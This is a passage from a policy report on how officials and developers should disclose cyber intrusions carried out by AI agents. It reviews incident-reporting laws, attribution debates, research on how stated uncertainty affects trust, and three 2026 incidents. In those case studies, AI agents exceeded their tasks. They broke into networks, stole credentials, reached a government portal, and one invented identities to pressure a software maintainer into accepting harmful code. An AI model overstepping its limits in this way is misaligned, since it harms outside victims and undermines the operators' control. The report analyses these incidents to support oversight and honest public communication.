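The company with the best evidence may be the one that caused the harm. A developer that admits responsibility is fairly credible, because even a company that wants publicity has little reason to confess to someone else's attack. A denial deserves less weight. In the example above, if an honest developer reports no match, the chance that an agent overstepped falls from 4.5% to 2.3%. If developers would hide half of their matches, the same report lowers it only to 3.4%.

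Technical safeguards help, but they can't prove that a developer has handed over everything. Tamper-evident logs link each entry to the one before it, so anyone can see if an entry has been altered. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating AI agents, notes that such logs can prove that the recorded entries are intact, but not that the record is complete. An action that the system never recorded leaves no broken link. The paper also notes that defendants often can't inspect the proprietary systems that produced the evidence against them. A government that relies on a developer's own summary is in a similar position.

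Investigators can rely less on the developer by taking their own copy of the raw records early and comparing the times and commands with the victim's logs. A developer can edit its own logs but not the victim's. Until investigators have made that comparison, officials who repeat the developer's account should attribute it to the developer.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep data and documents. The office's officials can also enter premises, copy records and question staff. But they can use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it is unclear how much they could pass on to a government that wants to explain an attack to the public.

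### When developers have to tell a government

If the law requires developers to report incidents, a government may hear from the developer before it hears from a victim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

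Few intrusions are likely to count as critical safety incidents. The law covers death or injury resulting from theft of, tampering with, or loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is covered if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's network and hurts nobody may not fit any of these categories.

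The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally (Goodwin, 2025). The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and the legislators and governor who receive them may see redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual report on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* (State of California).

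In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. Developers who sign the code also agree to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and to keep incident records for at least five years. The code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules.

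A separate duty in Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page shows that a company may send an incomplete first report, but must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect the investigation.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline |
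|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
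| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incident | 15 days |

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds few companies yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules are now due in December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market by December 2027 will come under the rules only if their makers substantially modify them. Under the Omnibus, some reports also go to the AI Office instead of national regulators, mainly when the same company built both the model and the system that uses it.

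The wording of the shortest EU deadlines is open to interpretation. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible (DLA Piper, 2025). If a hospital gets its records back after a week, the disruption may not qualify, although harm to a patient could.

In every case the developer has to notice first. Suppose hospitals lose their records on 1 March and the developer discovers on 20 March that its agent was responsible. Under the EU code it has until 22 March to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, and under SB 53 it could have until 4 April. By then the government has been answering questions for weeks, and no company has missed a deadline. These rules do not require the government to pass the report on to the public.

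### Whether to name a culprit early

Governments already disagree about when to name the people behind cyberattacks. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared 164 official attributions to foreign states: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, argue that naming attackers more often is not always better and that a government should first decide what it wants to achieve.

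Naming an attacker early can help others defend themselves. Egloff and Smeets quote Anne Neuberger, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, who said that network administrators fix a weakness faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it. Administrators get more warnings than they can act on, so naming the attacker makes a warning more urgent. Naming attackers can also delay them. Researchers at Columbia University studied disclosures about nine hacking groups and found that the disclosures did not deter the groups, but that the groups paused their operations afterwards.

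A government may also be unable to choose when the public finds out, because security companies often track the same hackers and may publish first. Egloff and Smeets advise officials who can't control the flow of information to plan a more active public response in advance.

One reason to wait for certainty is that governments have sometimes blamed the wrong party. It is also hard to infer intent from damage. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that he said was meant to measure the size of the internet, but a bug made it spread out of control and disable many computers. Someone who saw only the damage could have taken it for sabotage. Damage from an AI agent that oversteps its task could be misread in the same way.

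Intelligence agencies have a further reason to wait. If a government announces that it knows who broke in, the attackers may work out how it knows and change their methods or go quiet. An allied agency watching the same group may also lose its access. A government can still act before it tells the public. In April 2018 the Netherlands caught and expelled Russian military intelligence officers who were trying to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, but it did not tell the public until October.

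Secrecy makes official claims harder to check. Egloff has argued that public attributions by states and companies are often neither transparent nor verifiable, according to the University of Oxford. Eichensehr (2020) wants a clear standard of evidence and prefers many attributors, both governmental and private, to a single international body. An outside company may be able to confirm a finding from its own data without exposing a government's sources. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* proposes that states explain their reasoning with "reasonable transparency" while holding some information back.

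Much of this debate assumes that a hostile state or group is responsible. If an AI agent has merely overstepped its task, there may be no adversary to deter, and naming its developer is unlikely to expose an intelligence source. The main reason to wait is then to get the facts right. But officials often don't know at first which kind of incident they face, and agencies will want to protect their sources until they can rule out a foreign intelligence service.

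In the meantime they can publish the technical signs of the attack, such as the addresses it came from and the weakness it used, which help other victims no matter who was behind it. An agent with web access could in principle read the announcement, so investigators who want to trace the agent with a planted phrase should do so first.

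## How people respond when officials say they are not sure

Officials have to make many public statements before investigators know whether a person directed an attack. Psychologists have tested in dozens of experiments whether admitting doubt makes a speaker look incompetent. It does for some kinds of doubt and some wordings but not for others, though officials and scientists often assume it does in general.

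An official who says that the evidence for an AI attack is thin wants people to be less sure that an AI did it. The statement does harm if people also lose trust in the official, because they may then ignore the next instruction about water or medicines.

### Three kinds of doubt

The public could hear about three kinds of uncertainty after the hospitals lost their patient records. An official might give a range, saying that the attack has hit between nine and 14 hospitals. An official might reveal that the evidence is weak by saying that investigators have logs from only one hospital. Or the public might learn that experts disagree, with the cyber agency suspecting an AI agent and the police suspecting a criminal gang.

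Different kinds of uncertainty affect an audience differently. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) collected 68 experiments from 48 publications, with nearly 39,000 participants, and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Most of the negative effects came from disagreement among experts. In 17 of the publications, it lowered people's belief in the message, the credibility of the source or their sense of how sure scientists were, and Gustafson and Rice counted no cases where it helped. A likely reason is that listeners learn that some experts think the claim is wrong.

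By the same count, ranges and probabilities either helped or made no difference. Gustafson and Rice's table includes a partial exception from 1995 experiments on chemical hazards, in which giving a range raised trust but lowered the source's perceived expertise. A government would not want that trade-off during an attack. Many of the 68 experiments used small groups of students, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any single result.

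The effect of admitting weak evidence is harder to predict. Gustafson and Rice list six publications in which pointing out a gap in knowledge helped and seven in which it hurt. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tested labels for the quality of the evidence that eye protection reduces the risk of COVID-19. Labels calling the quality low or uncertain reduced people's trust in the information and their use of it by about the same amount, and giving the reason for the rating did not help. A "high quality" label had no effect, which suggests that people assume evidence is good unless told otherwise. A minister who mentions "a technical finding" without describing its quality will therefore sound surer than the investigators are.

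One remedy is to tell people that early findings often change. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes research in which readers found tentative findings less credible until they were also told that tentative results are normal in science. The researchers did not vary how tentative the findings were, so the remedy is promising but unproven.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that sources are seen as less credible when half the experts assert a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half deny it than when all of them agree that the matter is uncertain. So if two agencies can honestly agree that they do not yet know whether a person directed the attack, they should say so jointly. If they disagree, reporters will probably find out, and the agencies would do better to explain which missing evidence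 would settle the matter.

### What ranges and vague words cost

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure for unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

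Participants then rated their trust in the number from 1 to 7. The average was 4.52 for the bare figure, 4.31 for the range and 3.51 for the vague sentence. The gap between the bare figure and the range was small enough to be chance. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same for the bare figure (4.55) and the range (4.58), but fell to 4.19 for the vague sentence.

In later experiments, doubling the width of the range made little difference. When a news story said "an estimated 116,000", readers did not notice any uncertainty, so an official who says "an estimated" has not really disclosed doubt. Another experiment tested figures on migration from the EU with 1,050 people chosen to resemble the British population. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

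Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the first four experiments and measured each loss of trust in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's ratings around the average.

| Loss of trust, compared with no stated doubt | Range around the number | "Could be higher or lower" |
|---|---|---|
| In the number | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| In the source | 0.03 (could be zero) | 0.21 |

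A loss of 0.55 means that roughly 71% of the people who saw no expression of doubt trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague sentence did. If the sentence had made no difference, that share would be 50%. For trust in the source, a loss of 0.21 corresponds to about 58%. That drop is small, but it could matter to a government that needs nearly everyone to follow an instruction.

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News site in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment saw, at random, "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%", and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. The range made readers see the figure as less certain, but it did not reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The BBC test did not include the vague sentence that had reduced trust in the earlier experiments, so it supports only the finding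 about ranges. The respondents were also volunteers who already trusted the statisticians.

The main replication, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 emergency in spring 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale but had no clear effect on trust in its producers. Saying instead that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust in the number by 0.26 points and in its producers by 0.12. A further study of 2,309 British adults found no loss of trust in the source from either wording, whether the figure described last week's deaths or forecast next week's. Kerr and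 colleagues also cite a contrary result, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists generally.

### How far the evidence reaches

The most recent synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of the 28, 23 found no effect either way. But most used invented settings with no real communicator, and none tested people who were living through a power cut. Only six had a government institution as the sender, and almost all measured trust immediately after people had read the text, according to *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (Reporterzy.info, 2026), a summary in a Polish media magazine.

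The most reassuring evidence is about uncertain numbers, but officials' uncertainty about the cause of an attack will seldom be numerical. A statistician who is unsure how many people are out of work can give a range, but an investigator who is unsure whether a criminal gang or an AI agent was responsible cannot. Officials can still give ranges for things they can count, such as the number of hospitals affected or the hours needed for repairs.

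Gustafson and Rice's review includes the closest evidence about an unfamiliar threat, a 2018 experiment by Han and colleagues in which 2,701 Americans read about a new pandemic disease and a vaccine. Messages that stressed what scientists did not know made the information less credible and the disease seem less dangerous. In an earthquake experiment with 750 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, however, explaining the limits of a risk estimate increased trust in the scientists. The residents already knew that earthquakes happen there, which may explain part of the difference.

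No experiments have tested statements about an AI attack. In the nearest recent study, American public health researchers found in January 2026 that people responded better to announcements about a local health investigation when the announcements expressed compassion, admitted uncertainty and explained what investigators were doing. But the messages combined these elements, so admitting uncertainty may not have been what helped.

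Doubt about the cause must also not make people doubt the advice. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025), American and Norwegian participants read about a trial of wearing glasses to avoid COVID-19. Those who also read about the uncertainty in the result were less willing to wear glasses if cases surged. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, but a household could come to harm if it heard "we are not sure what happened" and concluded that officials were also unsure about boiling the water. An official can prevent this by giving the instruction first and saying that it applies whoever was responsible.

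### What "likely" means to different people

Most officials prefer to say how probable an explanation is in words rather than numbers, but readers interpret those words in very different ways. In a study published in 2014 by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, more than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the UN's climate science panel, which defines terms such as "very likely" (a probability of more than 90%). Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and the pattern was much the same across countries and languages. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers next to the word.

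Intelligence agencies have the same problem, and some have given their terms fixed meanings. The US does this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and Britain has a "probability yardstick" for its analysts.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
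| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

These scales help analysts talk to each other, but the public has never seen them. In January 2021 British scientific advisers wrote of a "realistic possibility" that a new coronavirus variant was deadlier. On the yardstick that phrase means close to an even chance, but a listener who didn't know the yardstick could take it for a remote worry or a grave warning.

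Readers understand a probability term better when its numerical range appears right beside it than when the scale is published elsewhere. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American probability terms on 924 people. When the range stood in brackets straight after the term, readers' estimates agreed with the official meaning 66% of the time, against 32% with no guide. A link to the full table or a pop-up box helped little. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) also recommends putting numbers beside probability words in information about medicines. A spokesperson can do the same aloud by saying "likely, by which we mean about two chances in three".

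The likelihood that a claim is true is also different from confidence, which is how good the evidence behind that estimate is, and so how far new evidence might move it. This statement includes both: "It is very likely (80–95%) that people directed this attack, but our confidence is low because we have not yet compared the developers' records with the victims' logs." In the worked example about machine speed, officials put the likelihood of human direction at 94%, and then a single match with a developer's test run reduced it to 4%. Giving only the 94% would have been accurate but would still have misled people about how settled the question was.

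The US directive tells analysts not to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 more likely came from research than from nature. A listener could easily take "low confidence" to mean that the agency thought a research origin was unlikely. For the public, two sentences work better: "We think there is about a nine in ten chance that people were behind this attack. Records we expect on Thursday could change our minds."

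### Four phrases officials use

Experiments on the stock phrases of emergency briefings are scarce, so the case against them rests mostly on logic and past examples.

**"There is no evidence of an AI attack."** Officials say this both when they have searched thoroughly and found nothing and when they have barely begun to look. Many listeners take it to mean that there was no AI attack. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected against a second infection. Many people thought this meant that recovery gave no protection, and the next day the organisation had to explain that it expected most patients to have some. Finding no evidence is informative only if the search would probably have found some had there been an attack. A better statement describes the search: "We have examined the logs at all eleven hospitals.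 An AI agent would normally leave traces there, and we have found none." A flat denial also leaves no room for new findings. *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues) found that a health authority that had admitted uncertainty when announcing "no link" was better protected against a loss of trust once the evidence changed.

Companies and agencies often say "We have no indication that data was stolen" in the first days after an intrusion. This usually means that investigators have found nothing so far in the places they have checked. Customers take it to mean that their data is safe, and may not change their passwords. The statement is especially weak when the records that would show a theft are missing. Some of these records were missing after the agents traced by Majid and colleagues had finished. An honest version would be: "We have not found signs that anyone copied patient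 records, but two hospitals' logs are missing, so we may never be certain about those. Patients there should watch for suspicious messages."

The statement "We cannot rule out an autonomous AI attack" is literally true of almost any failure on the first day, because nobody has had time to exclude anything. But listeners reasonably assume that officials have a reason for mentioning a possibility, so they take the statement as a hint that AI was involved. It also lends itself to headlines containing "AI attack". It is clearer to name the other explanations and say which is most likely: "We are looking at a faulty update, a criminal attack and an AI agent acting on its own. A faulty update looks most likely at the moment, and nothing so far points to an AI agent." The hospital statement suggested earlier, in which investigators "have not ruled out a faulty update", would also be clearer if it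 said how likely that was.

A bare percentage, like the "98%" in a statement about the US outages of November 2026, sounds like a measurement, but listeners need to know what it refers to. It might be the chance that an AI took part, the chance that no person directed it, or the share of the evidence that investigators have examined. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant. In the four European cities, the most popular answer was, wrongly, that it would rain for 30% of the time. For an attack, a better statement would be: "We are almost certain, more than 95%, that an AI agent carried out the commands. We do not know whether a person told it to, and we are not putting a number on that yet." Giving a range for a probability that nobody has calculated would only add false precision.

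### Whether stated doubt feeds rumour and political attack

Press officers reasonably object that if the government says it does not know who shut down the hospitals, someone else will claim to know, and a confident lie spreads more easily than a careful "perhaps". Opponents can also use the doubt against the government. Tobacco companies spent decades exploiting honest scientific uncertainty about smoking, and an AI developer facing a lawsuit could do the same with an honest official statement that it is unclear whether its agent was responsible.

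The evidence tests only parts of this objection. The experiments on trust did not measure rumour, and participants read a message without a rival telling them that the government was hiding something. Rumours can start without officials expressing doubt, though, as the false missile alert in Hawaii showed. Political opponents can also exploit a confident statement, particularly one that turns out to be wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022) suggests that unwarranted certainty can bring an early advantage and a later loss.

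Findings conflict on whether expressing doubt divides people along political lines. The migration experiment found no such effect. But in a 2015 experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to reconcile such results in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They expected stated doubt to reduce trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. If so, people convinced that an AI attacked the hospitals would resent an official who hedged, while sceptics might trust the official more. This gives officials little reason to hide their doubt, because certainty would annoy the sceptics instead.

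Warning people that others will try to exploit official uncertainty may also help. In two climate change experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review, claims of scientific disagreement made people think scientists were less sure, but not when researchers had warned them about the misleading argument beforehand. An official could say in a briefing, "We do not know yet who did this. You will hear people say today that they do, so ask them what they have seen that we have not." Nobody has tested such a line during an attack.

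The objection is strongest where people already distrust the government. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* (2025) summarises earlier research in which, under low trust, admitting uncertainty could look like dodging responsibility. It also reports that people were more likely to mistrust denials of uncertainty and claims of absolute safety than admissions of doubt. Officials with little public trust can counter the impression of dodging by following each "we do not know" with the name of the person responsible for finding out, what that person is checking, and when the public will hear the result.

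## Intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026, and what was disclosed

Between July and September 2026, Hugging Face, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Australian government each had to tell the public about an AI agent that had acted against other people's systems. In all three cases, a developer or the institute was training or testing the agents, and they went beyond the limits their operators intended. Nobody lost a service they depended on, so the three organisations had far more choice about when to speak than a minister would have with hospitals offline.

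### Hugging Face: an unknown attacker, then OpenAI

In July an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network, stole credentials and moved between the company's computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week and published an account on Thursday 16 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company was sure of this because it had used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. It also disclosed what it didn't know, including which AI model the agent used. It suggested the model might have been either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions.

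Both suggestions were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had run the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The company called its findings preliminary, but it stated the cause as a fact ("we now know"). It was slightly more careful about the models' motive, writing that "all evidence suggests" they were fixated on solving the test.

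Hugging Face had admitted that it did not know which model was used, but it still wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary" and reported the intrusion to the police. The company had good evidence about the tool and none about the intent, yet its wording would have led readers to picture a criminal. When OpenAI came forward, The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

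Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and check their accounts for unusual activity. This advice made sense whether the intruder was a criminal or a runaway test, so, unlike the account of the cause, it did not need correcting on 21 July.

On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large. The next day it named outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike and the AI evaluator METR. By then it was under pressure to say more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details". Five days later,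 the headline of *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI eventually published a long technical report, which argues in one section that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That was reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also meant that OpenAI had tools that could have caught the agents and was not using them on this test.

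### The AI Security Institute: a tester reports on itself

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests the most capable AI models for danger. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Some contacted people with malicious files. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

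On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August. It was the first to speak publicly because only it knew the whole story, and it did not need to wait for a developer's logs because it was running the agents itself.

After a week of checking, the institute said it had run the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the runs. Scientific American reported that 17 of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could see from these figures that such behaviour was uncommon but not a fluke. The figures don't establish that Mythos 5 misbehaves more often than the other models, because that depends on how many of the 122 runs each model had.

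The institute said it was less certain about the cause. SecurityBrief UK reported that some runs had a configuration error that may have made the task harder, but the error did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had a legitimate way to finish. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, quoted the institute's technical paper, which reported that the attempts had failed and that "to the best of our knowledge" no real-world harm had resulted. People who had received a file most needed advice, and there was little for everyone else to do.

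The institute described what happened as "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", in a statement that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted. It could easily have played the incident down, because it had found no victims and because it warns others about dangerous agents but had let some loose itself. It also said that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, so readers could see which choices were its own.

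The institute published a full technical report, but it had investigated itself, so outsiders were relying on its own interpretation of its logs.

### The Medicare portal: a developer finds an old intrusion

In June 2026, while training an internal model, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, did not notice the intrusion.

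Most of what the public knows about the sequence of events comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, arranges the messages by date. The intrusion took place before dawn on 19 June, Australian time. (Some accounts say 18 June, probably because of the time difference.) OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

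Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not open OpenAI's email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but Services Australia did not contact it for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

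Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke first, from New York, on the morning of 24 September, Australian time. In his opening statement, he said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a government website and reached non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", and that investigators were still finding out which other government systems the agent had affected.

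Hours later the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, was much more definite. "No individual's medical data was accessed here," he said, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). "The system itself has not been in any way compromised." He also called the impact "relatively minor". The forensic investigation had not finished, so his certainty probably came from a wish to reassure. His claim about the system is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which said the model had made the server carry out its instructions, read some of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file on it. Most security staff would call that a compromise of the server, even if the agent saw nobody's medical records.

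Marles may be right about the medical data, because OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent reached patient records and the site held only statistics. But if investigators had found a single patient's file, the government would have had to retract Marles's flat denial and only update Albanese's statement.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the same day and said it had notified Australian officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). This was true but omitted the four weeks between the discovery and its email to officials. On 29 September the company apologised for both the intrusion and its response, and in early October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on AI (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).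 The reported scope had also grown by then. According to SBS News, the apology covered more than one website (*OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026), and Bot Mutiny counts four government systems.

The message to the public was reassurance, not instructions. If the files held only statistics, there was nothing for a patient to do.

### How long each disclosure took

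| | Hugging Face | AI Security Institute | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A weekend in July, probably 11–12 July | 25–28 July | 19 June |
| Detection | Early in the week of 13 July, by Hugging Face | 28 July, by the institute | By 12 August, by OpenAI |
| Notice to government | By 16 July, to law enforcement | The institute is part of the government | 10 September, to Services Australia; 19 September, to the Prime Minister's office |
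| First public statement | 16 July | 4 August | 24 September |
| Developer named in public | 21 July | 4 August | 24 September |

Australians learned of the Medicare intrusion 97 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, as far as the documents show, nobody knew about it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public. Ministers focused on OpenAI's delay, which Marles called "utterly unacceptable". Some of the government's delay was useful, because staff were closing the weakness and an early announcement could have pointed other intruders to it. The nine days it took the news to reach the Prime Minister's office are harder to justify.

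OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July, it had published preliminary findings five days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. The difference may be innocent, since checking an eight-week-old trace among billions of runs takes longer than recognising an intrusion that the victim has just described in public. But the Hugging Face intrusion was already public when OpenAI published its findings, whereas in August nobody outside OpenAI knew about the one in Australia. A government should not assume that a developer that quickly admits its role in a public incident will be as quick to disclose one that nobody else knows about.

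The 29 days were also nearly twice the longest deadline in California's SB 53, though that law probably doesn't cover an intrusion like this one.

Each incident came to light in a different way. Hugging Face found its intruder while the agent was still active. OpenAI says its security team also noticed something odd internally, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. At the AI Security Institute, the people running the test caught their own agents, although the maintainer of the software project had to deal with one of them alone. In Australia, only the developer noticed the Medicare intrusion, and only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to search its old records.

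Early statements about how widespread the problem is can therefore easily turn out to be wrong. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of AI agents. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier, but the directorate did not learn of it until September. If a reporter had asked that day whether anything similar had happened in Australia, the directorate could honestly have answered "we have no evidence of that", even though it had already happened.

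The same goes for claims that an attack is the first of its kind. OpenAI called the July intrusion "unprecedented". On 11 August, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the gym booking Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Medicare intrusion came before both, though it was much smaller than the one at Hugging Face. Officials who want to say "first" should say "first known", as Axios did.

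### When "autonomous" helped and when it hid a decision

In all three cases, an agent had chosen to do something nobody had asked for. Whether saying so helped depended on what else the speaker said.

The word "autonomous" helped most in the institute's account. Cyber Daily quotes the institute's phrase "autonomous, unsanctioned action", and "unsanctioned" matters as much as "autonomous" because it means that someone was in charge of the agents and had not approved what they did. The institute also gave the number of runs, the models and the test conditions, so readers could distinguish what the agents had done from what the testers had decided.

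Hugging Face's use of the word "autonomous" helped other security teams but misled nearly everybody else. Defenders learned to expect thousands of actions at machine speed, and the company also advised them to have a capable AI model ready on their own computers, because commercial models may refuse to analyse attack code. But the word described how the intruder worked, not who was behind it. On 20 July, Axios interpreted it in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) as a sign that hacking was moving from "AI-assisted" to "AI-led", which still suggests human hackers. During those five days, a careful statement would have been: "An AI agent carried out this intrusion. We do not know whether a person told it to, or whose agent it is."

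OpenAI's post of 21 July focuses on the models' temperament, describing them as "hyperfocused" and going "to extreme lengths". It also discloses the company's own decisions, but they are scattered through the text. OpenAI chose to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, reduced their refusals, ran them without the usual filters and relied on a test environment that did not contain them. The post's title presents the event as a partnership to address an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate went further, writing of testing that "demonstrated" advanced techniques and of models that "accessed" Hugging Face, wording that would suit a successful trial.

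The word "autonomous" is most informative in the Medicare case because the agent's task was harmless and involved no hacking, whereas the agents that entered Hugging Face were in a hacking test. Even here, the word can draw attention away from what the company did. In its apology, reported in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge", which makes it sound bound to happen somewhere. OpenAI also explained that the model was for internal use and did not have the safeguards it applies to public products, which was a choice the company had made.

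A minister could have put both facts into a few sentences: "An AI agent broke into our statistics website. Nobody told it to. OpenAI was training the agent without the safeguards it uses on its public products, and took up to eight weeks to notice." Listing the company's decisions prevents people from using "the AI did it" as a substitute for an explanation, a habit older than AI. It doesn't settle whether the company broke the law, which Albanese asked a taskforce to examine.

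### Press and public reaction

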